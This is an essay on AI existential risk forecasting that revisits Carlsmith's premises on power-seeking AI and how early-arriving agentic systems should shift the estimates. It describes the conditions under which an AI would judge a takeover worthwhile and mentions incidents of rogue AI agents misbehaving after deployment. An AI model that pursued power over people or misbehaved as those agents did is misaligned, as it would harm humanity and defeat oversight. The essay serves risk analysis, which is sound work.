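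His main example suggests that a direct estimate can suffer from the same problem. Suppose that, some years before GPT-6 exists, you are 80% sure it will be "scary smart". Asked directly for the probability of doom, you say 10%. If you split the question, you might say 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. But if you would say 50% once you actually saw a scary smart GPT-6, your answer today should be 42%. The direct estimate is the furthest from that figure, and splitting the question brings it a little closer. Carlsmith corrected his own estimate in a similar way, by working out the conditional probability his numbers implied and asking whether he believed it.

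Carlsmith considers the objection that fear may worsen people's judgment. Someone with a flying phobia knows they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate now because of that. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more, because he will have seen far more of what AI is like by then. But in 2022 he could only predict how he would feel, and a reader who expects to feel calmer has little reason to follow him.

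The essay also explains that a consistent forecaster never gives more than a 50% chance that their probability will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Within those limits, a rise can be quite predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. If there isn't, a sign one mile ahead will tell you. Your risk of dying is 8% now, and there is an 80% chance that it will rise to 10% after the first mile, when you see no sign.

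Under Carlsmith's 2021 numbers, his estimate had a 52% chance of rising to 9.9% and a 48% chance of falling to almost nothing, which averages 5.1%. So a rise to 9.9% is not evidence that the original 5% was a mistake. If his estimate instead rose to 50% when APS systems arrived under strong incentives, something else would have to explain most of the increase, such as new evidence about alignment or an error in his later premises.

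Carlsmith thinks he probably made an error. Soon after publishing his estimate, he more than doubled it, which by his own rule he should have thought less than 50% likely. He wasn't sure that enough worrying evidence had arrived in the meantime to justify the increase.

If his revised figure of "above 10%" still included a 52% chance for the first two premises, the other four must multiply to more than 19%, and that would be his estimate in 2026, now that both look true. Greater confidence in the first two can't fully explain the revision, because even certainty about both gives only 9.9% with his original figures for the rest. To get above 10%, he had to raise at least one later premise or allow more for routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover. The essay suggests he raised the later premises, since he was dissatisfied with his estimate of the danger once APS systems exist.

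### Whether the remaining premises should rise too

A pessimist would say that the first two premises coming true is evidence for the rest, through the kind of common cause Soares and Carlsmith discussed. If APS systems had arrived by 2070, that would have been weak evidence, since Carlsmith thought it 65% likely, but their arrival by 2026 is much more surprising. He didn't give probabilities for individual years, but spreading the 65% evenly up to 2070 would put only about seven percentage points before the end of 2026.

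Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to the grim view that alignment is very hard and failure nearly always fatal, and APS systems then arrive this early. How much the forecaster should update depends on how much more likely such an early arrival was under the grim view than under its rivals. If it was four times as likely, the 20% should rise to 50%. If it was only one and a half times as likely, the 20% should rise to 27%.

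The smaller figure seems closer. As a participant in the 2025 thread pointed out, Yudkowsky had gone on record with a median for AGI "well before 2050", and he should get credit for that. But people can expect AI soon without expecting it to kill anyone. The anonymous engineer gave premise 1 a 90% chance, higher than Soares's 85%, and still put the overall risk at about 2%. If early AI counts in the pessimists' favour, a long delay would have had to count against them. Carlsmith complains in *Predictable updating about AI risk* that some of them want credit for successful predictions without losing any confidence when the evidence doesn't appear.

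Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of alignment has little to do with when advanced AI arrives. This is a good reply to part of the pessimist's argument, but early arrival still leaves people less time to solve the problem. Carlsmith tempered his pessimism about fully aligning AI by saying that "50 years is a long time to make progress in this respect". That is much less reassuring if the first APS systems arrive after about five years. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares said he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

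Early arrival also leaves more time for a catastrophe before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline. If the first APS systems had appeared in 2065, misaligned ones would have had only five years to do a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity, whereas systems that exist in 2026 have 44. Carlsmith's 65% and 40% for premises 4 and 5 had to cover both early and late arrival, so both should now go up a bit, even for someone whose views about AI haven't changed. Raising premises 3, 4 and 5 by ten percentage points each would bring the total to 18%.

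There is reason to change the estimate less if the first APS systems are fairly weak and more powerful ones come much later, because researchers will have years to study systems that already plan, and governments will have more warnings to respond to. The early arrival of weak systems would be bad news only if capabilities then rose too quickly for anybody to use the time.

Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* explains why the existence of capable planners doesn't settle the later premises. To have good reason to attempt a takeover, an AI must be able to make and carry out plans, including plans for taking over. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help. An AI that only wants to deliver a cup of coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. The AI must also prefer its best takeover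 plan to its best peaceful option, which depends partly on how likely the plan is to succeed and how much the AI would mind failing.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily, in many different ways. If takeover is difficult, an AI that wants more power might still decide that trying isn't worth it. Premise 1 is about an AI's ability to plan and its understanding of what power brings, and is much less about its goals or its chances of success. So the truth of premise 1 shouldn't push premises 4 and 5 close to certainty. Carlsmith adds, though, that many sceptics may doubt that AI will ever become powerful enough to take over easily, and that they would worry much more if they really imagined that it had.

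### Signs of how hard alignment is

The rogue agents are some evidence for raising Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and these problems seem to have got past whatever testing there was. But we can't tell from a list of incidents how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the times they worked as intended. These incidents also caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith thought smaller accidents like these might prompt people to act in time, so they could lower the probability of premise 4 if companies and governments respond well.

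Hubinger's assessment is more pessimistic. On 9 September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one. This assessment supports a higher probability for premise 3 if the premise is about superintelligence, but his view that current models carry little risk supports a lower one if it is about the APS systems that already exist. Both views are one researcher's judgements rather than experimental results.

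Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure should think 9.9% is too low, since he gives a higher probability to a worse outcome within a much shorter time. Other researchers' estimates are often higher too. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports odds of 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher" for an AI catastrophe.

In Silver's case, the standard was a prediction-market price three times what his remaining stages implied. Carlsmith's 9.9% is at the low end of the range of researchers' odds that Axios reports. To reach 20%, his last four premises would have to average 67% instead of 56%. The researchers' odds are a much poorer standard than a market price, because many people who study AI risk chose to do so after becoming worried about it. Some may also be counting human misuse of AI or catastrophes after 2070, which Carlsmith left out.
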